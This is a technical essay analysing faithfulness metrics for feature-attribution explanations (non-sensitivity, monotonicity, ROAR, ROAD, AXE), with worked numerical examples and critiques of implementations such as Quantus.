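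Finally, BEExAI averages the curve over the whole dataset before it compares any steps, whereas Liu and colleagues define their score for each input. Suppose two inputs have gains of (6, 1, 2) and (2, 4, 1) in their attributed orders. Each has one pair of neighbours in order and one out of order, so their scores average ½. The average gains are 4, 2.5 and 1.5, which are in order, so BEExAI would report 1, leaving aside the problem with the first point. Averaging first also leaves only *d* − 1 comparisons for the whole dataset, where *d* is the number of features. The smallest dataset in the benchmark has three features, so its score can only be 0, ½ or 1, however many rows it contains.

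## Non-sensitivity: the definition and what follows from it

Non-sensitivity ignores the order of the attribution scores and depends only on which of them are zero. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez build it from the same expected losses *eᵢ* as their monotonicity metric. They form two sets:

$$A_0 = \{i : a_i = 0\}, \qquad X_0 = \{i : e_i = 0\}$$

*A*₀ contains the features with an attribution score of zero, and *X*₀ contains the features with no measured influence. The metric is the size of their symmetric difference:

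$$\text{score} = |A_0 \,\triangle\, X_0|$$

This is the number of features that belong to exactly one of the two sets. It ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to the total number of features.

Suppose a model receives five features but uses only three, *f* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃, and the attribution is (3, 0, 1, 0.5, 0).

| Feature | Attribution | Influences the output | In *A*₀ | In *X*₀ | Error |
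|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 3 | yes | no | no | none |
| *x*₂ | 0 | yes | yes | no | missed feature |
| *x*₃ | 1 | yes | no | no | none |
| *x*₄ | 0.5 | no | no | yes | false credit |
| *x*₅ | 0 | no | yes | yes | none |

The sets are *A*₀ = {*x*₂, *x*₅} and *X*₀ = {*x*₄, *x*₅}. They differ on *x*₂ and *x*₄, so the score is 2. The attribution (3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) also scores 2, with two cases of false credit. So does (3, 0, 0, 0, 0), with two missed features. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would distinguish these cases without extra computation.

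### The axiom and its converse

False credit breaks the axiom Sensitivity(b), which has several names. Quantus lists Null Player and Dummy as other terms for non-sensitivity. Inconsistent naming is common in the field. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) cites a survey of close to a hundred metrics, which found papers using one name for different calculations and different names for the same property.

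The non-sensitivity metric counts violations of both the Sensitivity(b) axiom and its converse, so it is not equivalent to the axiom. The axiom requires zero attribution for every dummy feature, meaning one on which the model does not depend. The converse requires that only dummy features get zero, so an attribution violates it by assigning zero to a feature on which the model does depend. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe their metric in terms of the converse, as ensuring that a method assigns zero only to features on which the model does not depend, but they then say that this is in line with Sensitivity(b).

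A related axiom, Sensitivity(a), covers a small part of the converse. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) proves that both axioms hold for a simple rule that scores a group of features by how much the output changes when only that group moves from its baseline values to its actual values.

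Applied to single features, the same rule can get the worst possible non-sensitivity score. Let *f* = *x*₁*x*₂ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Moving either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so both features score 0. But each has an influence when the other is at its actual value of 1, so both count as missed and the result is 2 out of 2. Neither axiom is violated, since neither feature is a dummy and the input differs from the baseline in two features. (The rule is meant for interacting groups, and it gives the pair {*x*₁, *x*₂} a score of 1.)

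### Influence at a single input

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe *X*₀ as the features on which the model is not functionally dependent. But their formula varies only one feature and holds the others at their values in this particular input, so *X*₀ can contain features that the model uses as well as every dummy.

Consider

*f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂

at the input (1, 1). For inputs of 0 and 1, this is the logical "or": the output is 1 if at least one of the inputs is 1. When *x*₂ = 1, the formula reduces to 1 whatever the value of *x*₁, and the same holds the other way round. Both expected losses are therefore zero, and *X*₀ contains both features.

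The gradient with respect to *x*₁ is 1 − *x*₂, which is 0 here, so the gradient attribution is (0, 0). Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero average the gradient along the points (*t*, *t*), where it is 1 − *t*. The average is ½, so the attribution is (½, ½). Shapley values give the same result, because the feature added first gets a credit of 1 and the one added second gets 0.

| Attribution | Scores | Non-sensitivity | Errors if only true dummies belong in *X*₀ |
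|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | 2 | 0 |

The ranking of the methods depends entirely on which definition of *X*₀ the evaluator uses. The gradient's zeros are correct if the question is whether changing one input would change the result, but they do not help explain why the output is 1 and not 0. Nguyen monotonicity cannot resolve this because it is undefined when all the expected losses are equal.

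The same thing happens in ordinary models. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to tell which of 12 copyists wrote a sample from a medieval Bible, using ten measurements of the writing. The tree assigns a sample to copyist 7 under either of two rules, only one of which involves the upper and lower margins. The sample they explain with LIME satisfies the other rule, so changing the margins cannot alter its predicted class. If the loss depends only on the predicted class, both margins belong in *X*₀. LIME ranked the lower margin third and the upper margin fifth. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count this as correct because the tree uses both margins to recognise copyist 7, but it would be two errors under their non-sensitivity metric.

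To find the true dummies, an evaluator can repeat the calculation for many inputs and keep only the features whose expected loss is zero for every input. In the "or" function, one further input with *x*₂ = 0.5 would show that *x*₁ matters. The method can still miss a rare effect. If a feature changes the output only at the most extreme 1% of its values, a sample of 100 random draws has a 37% chance of containing none of those values.

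A feature can also have a zero attribution although it does influence the output at this input. Let

*f* = *x*₁ + (*x*₂ − ½)²

with *x*₁ = 1. The table compares two values of *x*₂. Integrated gradients again start from zero.

| *x*₂ | Gradient | Non-sensitivity | Integrated gradients | Non-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −¼) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

At *x*₂ = ½ the gradient is zero, although any other value of *x*₂ would raise the output. At *x*₂ = 1 the gradient is nonzero, but integrated gradients assign the feature zero attribution because the squared term is ¼ at both ends of the path.

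Integrated gradients also miss any feature whose value equals its baseline. With the average applicant as the baseline, a loan applicant with the average income of 4.5 and a debt of 2 gets the attribution (0, 4, 0). Occlusion and Shapley values with the same reference give the same result. But income varies across applicants with a standard deviation of 2, so its expected loss is 36 × 4 = 144, and income counts as missed under non-sensitivity. As with Nguyen monotonicity, the scores and the metric measure different quantities.

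### Size, number and threshold

Non-sensitivity does not depend on the size of an error. For the first loan applicant, the attributions (3, 4, 0.001) and (3, 4, 100) both score 1, although the second gives almost all of its credit to the phone digit. Likewise, for *f* = 100*a* + *b*, an attribution that misses *a* scores the same as one that misses *b*.

*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) measures the size of one kind of error with its Null Feature Metric, the share of the total attribution that goes to a feature known to have no effect. The phone digit's share is about 0.01% in the first attribution and 93% in the second. The metric requires a known null feature and does not detect missed features.

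The count also grows with the number of features. Twenty errors are negligible among the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image but not among 196 square patches. Dividing by the number of features puts the results on a common scale. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that process documents. Its version of non-sensitivity applies to groups of features, such as whole words and patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and measures influence by the relative variance of the output.

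Grouping changes what the metric tests, because all the features in a group are replaced together. In the "or" example, replacing both inputs with zero changes the output from 1 to 0, so the pair has an influence although neither input has one alone. If the evaluator adds the scores within the group, the gradient gives the pair 0 and misses this influence, while integrated gradients give it 1 and make no error. This reverses the result for single features, where integrated gradients make errors and the gradient does not. Adding scores can also create new zeros, since scores of 0.2 and −0.2 cancel out.

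Computers rarely produce exact zeros from long calculations, so an implementation needs a threshold below which a score counts as zero. Suppose five features have the scores 1, 0.2, 0.004, 0.00002 and 0, and only the first three influence the output.

| Threshold | Features counted as zero | Non-sensitivity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | fifth | 1 | false credit for the fourth |
| 0.001 | fourth and fifth | 0 | none |
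| 0.01 | third, fourth and fifth | 1 | third missed |

The measured influence also needs a threshold, because rounding can make it falsely zero. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, a probability rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. A pixel that lowers the logit from 20 to 19 then appears to have no influence. Measuring the logit instead avoids the problem.

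The choice of threshold matters most when nearly every feature has a small influence, as in many image models. Random scores drawn from a continuous range contain no exact zeros, so *A*₀ is empty and the result is the size of *X*₀. In Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's test on a function with six variables, two of them inactive, random scores therefore got 2, while three gradient-based methods got a perfect 0. If every feature has some influence, *X*₀ is empty as well and random scores also get a perfect 0.

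A sparse explanation, with only a few nonzero scores, does badly on the same model. Because the symmetric difference of two sets is at least as large as the difference between their sizes,

$$|A_0 \,\triangle\, X_0| \ge \big|\,|A_0| - |X_0|\,\big|$$

Suppose that all 1,000 features of a model have some influence, and that an explanation gives nonzero attributions to only the 20 most important. Its non-sensitivity score is 980, and it would be the same for any other choice of 20 features. An explanation that gave every feature an attribution of 1 would score 0.

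This conflicts with the philosophical idea behind the name, since robustness to unimportant details seems to favour leaving out tiny effects. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez capture that idea with effective complexity instead. An evaluator who reports both metrics can see whether an explanation scored poorly on non-sensitivity only because it is short.

### What to expect from each family of methods

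In theory, gradients and integrated gradients give every dummy a score of exactly zero. So do interventional Shapley values, which draw the missing features independently of the ones that are present. Changing a dummy never changes the output, so its gradient is zero everywhere, and so is each marginal effect in the Shapley average. The functions above show that the converse doesn't hold in general for any of these methods, since a feature with a score of zero may not be a dummy.

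**Conditional Shapley values.** Conditional Shapley values need not give dummies zero. They draw the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, so a dummy can earn credit for the information it carries about other features. Let *f* = *x*₁, let *x*₂ be an exact copy of *x*₁, and suppose that both equal 1 and have an average of 0. Knowing either feature reveals the other, so

*v*(∅) = 0, *v*({1}) = *v*({2}) = *v*({1, 2}) = 1

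Whichever feature comes first gets the full credit of 1, so averaging over the two orders gives (½, ½), even though the model never uses *x*₂. Interventional Shapley values give (1, 0), because they draw *x*₁ the same way whether or not *x*₂ is known.

The metric also has to draw values for the unknown feature, and Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow either rule.

| How the metric draws the unknown feature | *X*₀ | Interventional (1, 0) | Conditional (½, ½) |
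|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the other | {*x*₂} | 0 | 1 |
| Given the other | {*x*₁, *x*₂} | 1 | 2 |

Using the same rule for the metric as for the method does not improve the score of the conditional values. When the metric draws *x*₁ given *x*₂ = 1, it always gets 1, so even the one feature that the model uses appears to have no influence. Only the attribution (0, 0) would get a perfect score. The split (½, ½) is still defensible because, as Quantus's developers note, a model trained on two highly correlated features may use only one of them, and may use the other after retraining.

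Most programs estimate Shapley values from random samples, and the sampling scheme determines whether a dummy feature scores exactly zero. Suppose a program estimates a marginal effect as the difference between two average outputs, one with the dummy present and one without. If both averages use the same rows of data for the missing features, the outputs match row by row and the difference is zero. If each average uses its own random rows, the dummy gets a small nonzero score. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, each average would need about 200 million rows to reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.00001.

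**LIME.** Chance patterns in the altered copies can also mislead LIME's surrogate. Let *f* = *ab*, with an unused third feature *c*, and let 1 mean that a feature is present and 0 that it is absent. This is a deliberately tiny sample:

| *a* | *b* | *c* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear surrogate with coefficients (0, 0, 1) fits these four rows perfectly, so reweighting the rows would not change the coefficients. Both features that matter get zero and the dummy gets a nonzero coefficient, so the non-sensitivity score is 3 out of 3. With all eight combinations equally weighted, the coefficients are (½, ½, 0) and the score is 0. In practice LIME uses far more copies, which makes the errors in the coefficients small, but a small nonzero coefficient on a dummy still counts as a full error unless it falls below the threshold.

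Regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, can remove these leftovers. When the features vary independently, a penalty on the coefficients' absolute size (the lasso) moves each coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 1.2, the coefficients (3, 2, 1, 0.02, −0.01) become (1.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0). The two dummies now have coefficients of exactly zero, but so does the third feature, which is not a dummy. A penalty on the squared coefficients shrinks them but does not normally make any exactly zero. LIME's result on this metric may therefore depend more on its penalty, or on a limit on the number of terms, than on how well the surrogate fits.

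Stretching a class activation map from its internal grid to the size of the image blurs the boundary between zero and nonzero scores. A single nonzero cell in a 14 × 14 grid corresponds to 256 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, but bilinear interpolation, a standard way to stretch the grid smoothly, spreads it over as many as 1,024.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, identify a more basic problem that arises before the stretching. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each internal grid and uses that average as a single weight for the whole grid. Suppose a grid has two cells, with a value of 0.2 at the top and 0.9 at the bottom, and the rest of the network reads only the top one. The gradients are 1 and 0, so the weight is ½ and the scores are 0.1 and 0.45. The bottom cell gets the higher score even though the rest of the network does not read it.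 HiResCAM, a variant, avoids this by multiplying each cell by its own gradient, which gives scores of 0.2 and 0.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the effect occurs in a simple network with random starting weights and more than 20 filters (the pattern detectors that produce the grids). The expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the half that the network cannot use.

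They also trained a larger network, based on VGG16, with the connections from the lower part of its last grid permanently set to zero. A strip 54 pixels high at the bottom of the image, 24% of its area, then could not influence the output. The network still had the right label among its top five guesses for 87.0% of the test images, and Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of the strip. The strip contains 12,096 pixels, and each with a positive score would count as an error.

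Grad-CAM can also miss features that the network uses. Its last step replaces negative totals with zero, which removes areas that count against the predicted class.

### The Quantus version

Quantus uses a single replacement instead of the expectation over many values. By default, its non-sensitivity metric takes the absolute values of the attributions, divides them by the largest one, and replaces one feature at a time with black. The threshold for the attributions is 0.00001. The metric returns one number per input.

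A single replacement takes much less computation. A 224 × 224 image needs about 50,000 model runs with one replacement per pixel and about 5 million with 100 random draws per pixel. But one replacement can miss an influence that other values would reveal. In the squared example above, replacing *x*₂ = 1 with 0 leaves the output unchanged, while almost any other value would change it.

Pixels that are already black are a bigger problem, because replacing them with black does nothing. For example, suppose an image shows a white digit on a black background, and 600 of its 784 pixels are black. Suppose also that every pixel is white in some of the training images, that changing any pixel would affect the output, and that no gradient is exactly zero. Finally, suppose that integrated gradients, starting from a black image, give every white pixel a nonzero score.

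| How the metric measures influence | Size of *X*₀ | Gradient | Integrated gradients from black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with black | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| Expectation over the pixel's values | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to the 600 black pixels because they match the baseline. These zeros all count as correct when the metric replaces pixels with black, but as errors under the original definition. A comparison of the two methods on such images would mostly reflect the choice of replacement. Quantus also offers white, the mean, and random or uniform values as replacements.

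Dividing by the largest score makes the threshold relative, so a feature counts as zero if its score is less than one hundred-thousandth of the maximum. This is sensible when methods use different units, but one extreme score can push many others below the threshold. If one pixel scores 1,000, another that scores 0.005 counts as zero. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, a copy of the project's release notes, version 0.3.0 introduced scaling by the maximum because the previous default treated positive and negative values differently. Results from older versions may not be comparable with newer ones, even if the reported threshold is the same.

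The developers warn that the original authors have not verified the toolkit's metrics and that differences are likely. The descriptions can also be unreliable. One version of the toolkit's PyPI page describes non-sensitivity as whether the total attribution is proportional to the evidence at the output, but that property is completeness. An easy way to check an implementation is to run it on a small model with a known answer. For the five-feature example at the start of this section, with every input equal to 1 and replaced by 0, a correct implementation should return 2.

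## A worked example, and how the removal rule changes the scores

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried out both of their metrics on a function that is small enough to check by hand. It comes from a 1992 thesis by Jeong Soo Park and takes six inputs between 0 and 1, of which it uses four:

$$f(\mathbf{x}) = \tfrac{2}{3}e^{x_0+x_1} - x_3\sin x_2 + x_2$$

The other two, *x*₄ and *x*₅, are dummies. At the point (0.24, 0.48, 0.56, 0.99, 0.68, 0.86), the function's value is about 1.404. The explanations of this value come from gradients, input times gradient, integrated gradients and random scores.

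### The calculation

The exponential term equals 1.370 at this point. Its derivative with respect to *x*₀ or *x*₁ is the term itself, so both features have a gradient of 1.370. The gradient is 1 − 0.99 cos 0.56 = 0.161 for *x*₂ and −sin 0.56 = −0.531 for *x*₃.

Integrated gradients start from zero, where the function equals 0.667. The exponential term grows by 0.703 along the path, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ share this growth in proportion to their changes along it, 0.24 and 0.48. The integrals for *x*₂ and *x*₃ are 0.304 and −0.270. The four scores add up to 0.737, the difference between 1.404 and 0.667.

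With squared error as the loss and a uniform random draw *U* for the unknown feature, the expected losses of *x*₃ and *x*₀ are

$$e_3 = \sin^2(0.56)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(U-0.99)^2\big] = 0.282 \times 0.323 = 0.091$$

$$e_0 = \tfrac{4}{9}e^{0.96}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(e^U-e^{0.24})^2\big] = 1.161 \times 0.442 = 0.513$$

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez published the correlations but not the expected losses, so the losses in this table come directly from the formula. They also don't name the loss for this test, but absolute error would put the features in the same order.

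| Feature | Value | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₀ | 0.24 | 1.370 | 0.329 | 0.234 | 0.513 |
| *x*₁ | 0.48 | 1.370 | 0.657 | 0.469 | 0.181 |
| *x*₂ | 0.56 | 0.161 | 0.090 | 0.304 | 0.002 |
| *x*₃ | 0.99 | −0.531 | −0.526 | −0.270 | 0.091 |
| *x*₄ | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₅ | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Nguyen monotonicity, the dummies tie for last place in every column, so each gets rank 5.5.

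| | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Correlation with the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| Gradient | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.59 |

All three correlations match the published ones. The random scores had a correlation of 0.12 and a non-sensitivity of 2, while the three real methods each had a non-sensitivity of 0.

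The correlation of 0.59 is below the average of 0.71 for an attribution that gives both dummies zero and ranks the other four features at random. Even ranking those four in reverse gives 0.41, the lowest possible value with both dummies at zero, so the two correct zeros account for most of the correlation. Among the four active features alone, the correlations are 0.95 for the gradient, 0.4 for input times gradient and −0.4 for integrated gradients.

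### The same attributions under another removal rule

If the evaluator sets each feature to zero instead of drawing random values, the output changes by 0.292 for *x*₀, 0.522 for *x*₁, 0.034 for *x*₂ and 0.526 for *x*₃. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez did not run this version, but it needs only four more evaluations of the formula. The most important feature is now *x*₃, and *x*₀ drops from first to third.

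A third possibility is to replace each feature with 0.5, its average. The changes are then 0.407, 0.028, 0.009 and 0.260. This time *x*₁ hardly matters, because its value of 0.48 is close to the average.

| Attribution | Uniform draws | Zero | Average (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Input times gradient | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

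The gradient scores best of the three methods with uniform draws and with the average, but input times gradient scores best with zero, even though the function and the attributions are the same in every case. The effects of *x*₁ and *x*₃ under zero replacement are nearly equal. If their order were reversed, the correlations would be 0.90, 1 and 0.82, and input times gradient would still score best.

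The method that scores best under each removal rule resembles that rule. Input times gradient linearly estimates how much the output changes when a feature is set to zero. With a uniform draw, the typical change in a feature depends much less on its current value, so the slope matters most. Non-sensitivity is 0 for all three methods under all three rules because only the dummy features have no effect.

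All these replacement values lie within the function's normal input range, and the inputs are independent, so the usual complaint that a test feeds the model strange inputs doesn't apply. The rankings differ only because the three rules compare the input with different alternatives.

### Were integrated gradients wrong?

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that integrated gradients are unfaithful here because the method ranks *x*₀ below *x*₂ and *x*₃. They say the terms with *x*₂ and *x*₃ contribute less than the exponential term over the function's range, so not knowing *x*₀ would leave the output more uncertain.

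The claim about uncertainty is correct, but integrated gradients also attribute more to the exponential term. They give 0.703 to *x*₀ and *x*₁ together and only 0.034 to *x*₂ and *x*₃ together. The second total is small because its two attributions, 0.304 and −0.270, nearly cancel, but the metric discards the signs and compares the features one by one.

Integrated gradients give *x*₀ little of the total attribution because it is only 0.24 away from the zero baseline. Shapley values with the same baseline are 0.237, 0.466, 0.297 and −0.263, which rank the features in the same order, so the ranking is not specific to one method. The metric instead lets *x*₀ take any value between 0 and 1, and most of that range is far above 0.24.

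Changing the baseline shows how much of the low score comes from this mismatch. With a baseline of 0.5 for every input, integrated gradients give attributions of −0.411, −0.032, 0.022 and −0.248. These correlate at 0.94 with the expected losses, compared with 0.59 for the attributions from a zero baseline. When the average replaces the removed inputs, the attributions from the 0.5 baseline score a perfect 1.

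But using the same baseline for the method and the metric is not always enough. Integrated gradients from zero score only 0.71 when the metric also replaces features with zero. The metric removes *x*₂ while *x*₃ is at 0.99, where the two effects nearly cancel, but integrated gradients also include the earlier part of the path, where *x*₃ is still small and *x*₂ raises the output almost one for one.

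The case against integrated gradients is stronger if someone wants a short list of features to hold fixed. Integrated gradients rank *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ highest, which leaves the most uncertain feature free to vary, so Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez report an effective complexity of 4 for integrated gradients and 3 for the other two methods. They call *x*₂ negligible because its contribution is about 0.01*x*₂. That approximation replaces sin *x*₂ with *x*₂ and understates the effect, which reaches 0.17 when *x*₂ is close to 1, but *x*₂ is still the least important of the four features.

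### One news excerpt

In their second test, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explained how a convolutional network with 89% test accuracy classified one excerpt from the AG News Corpus, a collection of news items sorted by topic. In the excerpt, alleged mercenaries accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea deny breaching Zimbabwe's security laws.

| Method | Nguyen monotonicity | Effective complexity | Predictions kept |
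|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 17 | 77% |
| Input times gradient | 0.35 | 13 | 75% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.20 | 6 | 76% |

For the last column, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept the words each method ranked most important and replaced the rest with random words. The number of words kept equalled the method's effective complexity. With integrated gradients, keeping only six words, including "coup", "equatorial", "guinea" and "breaching", preserved the predicted topic about three times in four. The researchers conclude that integrated gradients found the most important group of words but could not accurately estimate each word's importance.

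The gradient came first on the Park function and last on the excerpt, which is a good reason not to generalise from either test. Each method gave 25 nonzero scores, and random scores for 25 features would reach 0.20 about 17% of the time and 0.35 about 4%, so even the best result here is only modest evidence of a better ranking. A single excerpt also can't show how much the difference between two methods varies across inputs. The result for six words is more convincing because the perturbation test checked it directly, but it also applies only to this excerpt.

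### True to the model or true to the data

When features are correlated, an evaluator has to decide whether replacement values should preserve the correlation. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe this choice for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They call removal "true to the model" when it ignores the correlation (interventional removal) and "true to the data" when it preserves the correlation (conditional, or observational, removal).

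The choice can reverse a metric's verdict. Take a linear model that Chen and colleagues use,

*f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃

at the input (1, 1, 1). All three features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of *r* and that *x*₁ is independent of both.

| Rule for drawing the unknown feature | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of the others | 2 | 8 | 18 |
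| Given the others | 2 | 8(1 − *r*) | 18(1 − *r*) |
| Given the others, with *r* = 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

These are the expected squared losses. With independent draws, *x*₃ matters most. With *r* = 0.9 and conditional draws, *x*₁ matters most, because *x*₂ and *x*₃ can each be guessed from the other. Interventional Shapley values are (1, 2, 3), so their Nguyen monotonicity falls from 1 to −0.5. Observational Shapley values are

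$$\left(1,\; 2+\tfrac{r}{2},\; 3-\tfrac{r}{2}\right)$$

or (1, 2.45, 2.55). They share the credit more evenly but keep the same order, so they also score 1 under the first rule and −0.5 under the second. An evaluator can't assume that observational attributions will do well on a metric that uses observational removal.

The argument for interventional removal is that it shows which features the model uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people in an American health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional Shapley value of zero. Its observational value was nonzero, even though the model didn't use it. Observational values can therefore help an auditor who suspects that a model is reconstructing a sensitive feature its developers left out.

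The main objection to interventional removal is that it creates impossible inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Defenders of the method can reply that the model still gives an output for such an input, and that changing one feature and comparing the outputs is the most direct way to find out whether the model uses that feature.

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the application, and report two experiments. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, setting feature *i* to its average lowers the output by the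 feature's interventional Shapley value, *βᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *μᵢ*), where *βᵢ* is the coefficient and *μᵢ* the average.

The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, and both recovered more than a random order did.

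But in the same experiment, an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and so spreads weight over correlated genes, did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. For a biologist looking for causal genes, changing the model was therefore faster than changing the removal rule, but this would not help someone auditing a model already in use.

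*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial, and runs its fairness audit with both kinds of Shapley value on four prediction tasks from US census data.

### Inputs the model never saw

Unrealistic inputs are an especially serious problem for images, because removing pixels leaves black holes or noise that no training photograph contains. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most fatal flaws of pixel flipping, a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels first and rewards a fast drop in the output. It compares attribution-based removal with random removal, using both zeros and random noise as replacements. The output drops partly because the removed pixels carried information and partly because removal creates an unnatural pattern of isolated pixels, so a scattered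 attribution can score well by damaging the image.

One reply is to use a gentler replacement. Blurring keeps a region's broad colours and avoids sharp edges, but it leaves some information in place, so an important region may appear to have little influence. Replacements drawn from a generative model of natural images look more realistic than blurring, but they bring back the dispute over correlation, because the generative model may use the surroundings to restore what the evaluator meant to remove.

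In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that the shape of the removed area also strongly affects the results, because it leaks information independently of the pixel values. For instance, if an attribution marks exactly the pixels of a bird, blacking them out leaves a silhouette of the bird. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), aims to reduce this leakage. It made evaluation strategies more consistent with one another and, because it needs no retraining, reduced computation by up to 99%.

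### Retraining without the features

A more thorough response is to train the model on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as ROAR (RemOve And Retrain).

1. Calculate an attribution for every input in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a given share of the features in each input, starting with the most important.
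3. Train a new model with the same architecture on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set. A larger drop counts in favour of the attribution method.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object that this measures the data instead of the model. Suppose a model uses *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, an exact copy of *x*₁. The attribution (1, 0) is correct. After ROAR removes *x*₁, the new model learns to use *x*₂ instead, and accuracy stays the same. The correct attribution scores no better than one that ranked an irrelevant feature first.

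*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* concedes the objection but argues that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed features were informative. It treats unchanged accuracy as ambiguous, because the features may have been unimportant or replaceable. This is a fair defence of ROAR as a check on positive results, but a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of the drop also penalises methods whose results are ambiguous.

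This can matter a lot on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when the pixels to remove were selected using integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. (DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks, and guided backpropagation is a modified gradient.) Grad-CAM and a few other methods did much better.

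To test the suspicion that smooth maps had an advantage, the paper smoothed the output of its own method, InputIBA. The smoothed version performed about as well as Grad-CAM. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a retrained network can make up for scattered gaps more easily than for a missing block. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), updated for a workshop in 2026, also finds a persistent bias towards blurry attributions in both ROAR and ROAD. The poor result for integrated gradients may therefore be due as much to the graininess of their maps as to which parts of the image they pick out.

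### Evaluation without altered inputs

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject all tests that alter the input. They propose three principles for judging explanations: the preferred explanation should be able to change with the input, it should be able to change with the model, and its score should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They discuss metrics other than monotonicity and non-sensitivity, but their third principle also rules out any version of those two that creates unrealistic inputs.

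One of their arguments is that a metric based on altered inputs may just favour explainers that make the same alterations. They consider metrics that measure how well an explainer's scores predict the model's response to a set of altered inputs. For any such metric, one can calculate the scores that predict best and present them as an explanation. With Gaussian noise and squared error, that explanation is a form of LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient. Nguyen monotonicity is circular in the same way.

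Their own metric, AXE, uses only existing data. It applies to tabular models that make a yes or no prediction, and it has four steps for each row.

1. Take the *n* features with the largest absolute scores.
2. Using only these features, find the *k* most similar rows in the dataset.
3. Predict the model's output for the row from its outputs for these neighbours.
4. Count a success if the guess matches the model's actual output.

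The final score is the share of successes. If a model approves everyone with an income above a threshold, people with similar incomes mostly get the same decision, so an explanation that attributes the decision to income scores close to 1. An explanation that attributes it to a phone digit scores lower, because people with similar digits get mixed decisions.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. Each model bases its decision on a protected feature, such as race or sex, when the input looks real, and on a harmless "foil" feature when the input looks artificial. The researchers built ten cases from data on credit, reoffending and crime rates, and checked whether each metric gave better scores to explanations that named the protected feature than to ones that named a foil.

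| Metric | Correct cases out of 10 |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 |
| Change in output when the top feature is perturbed | 7 |
| Change in output when an unimportant feature is perturbed | 3 |

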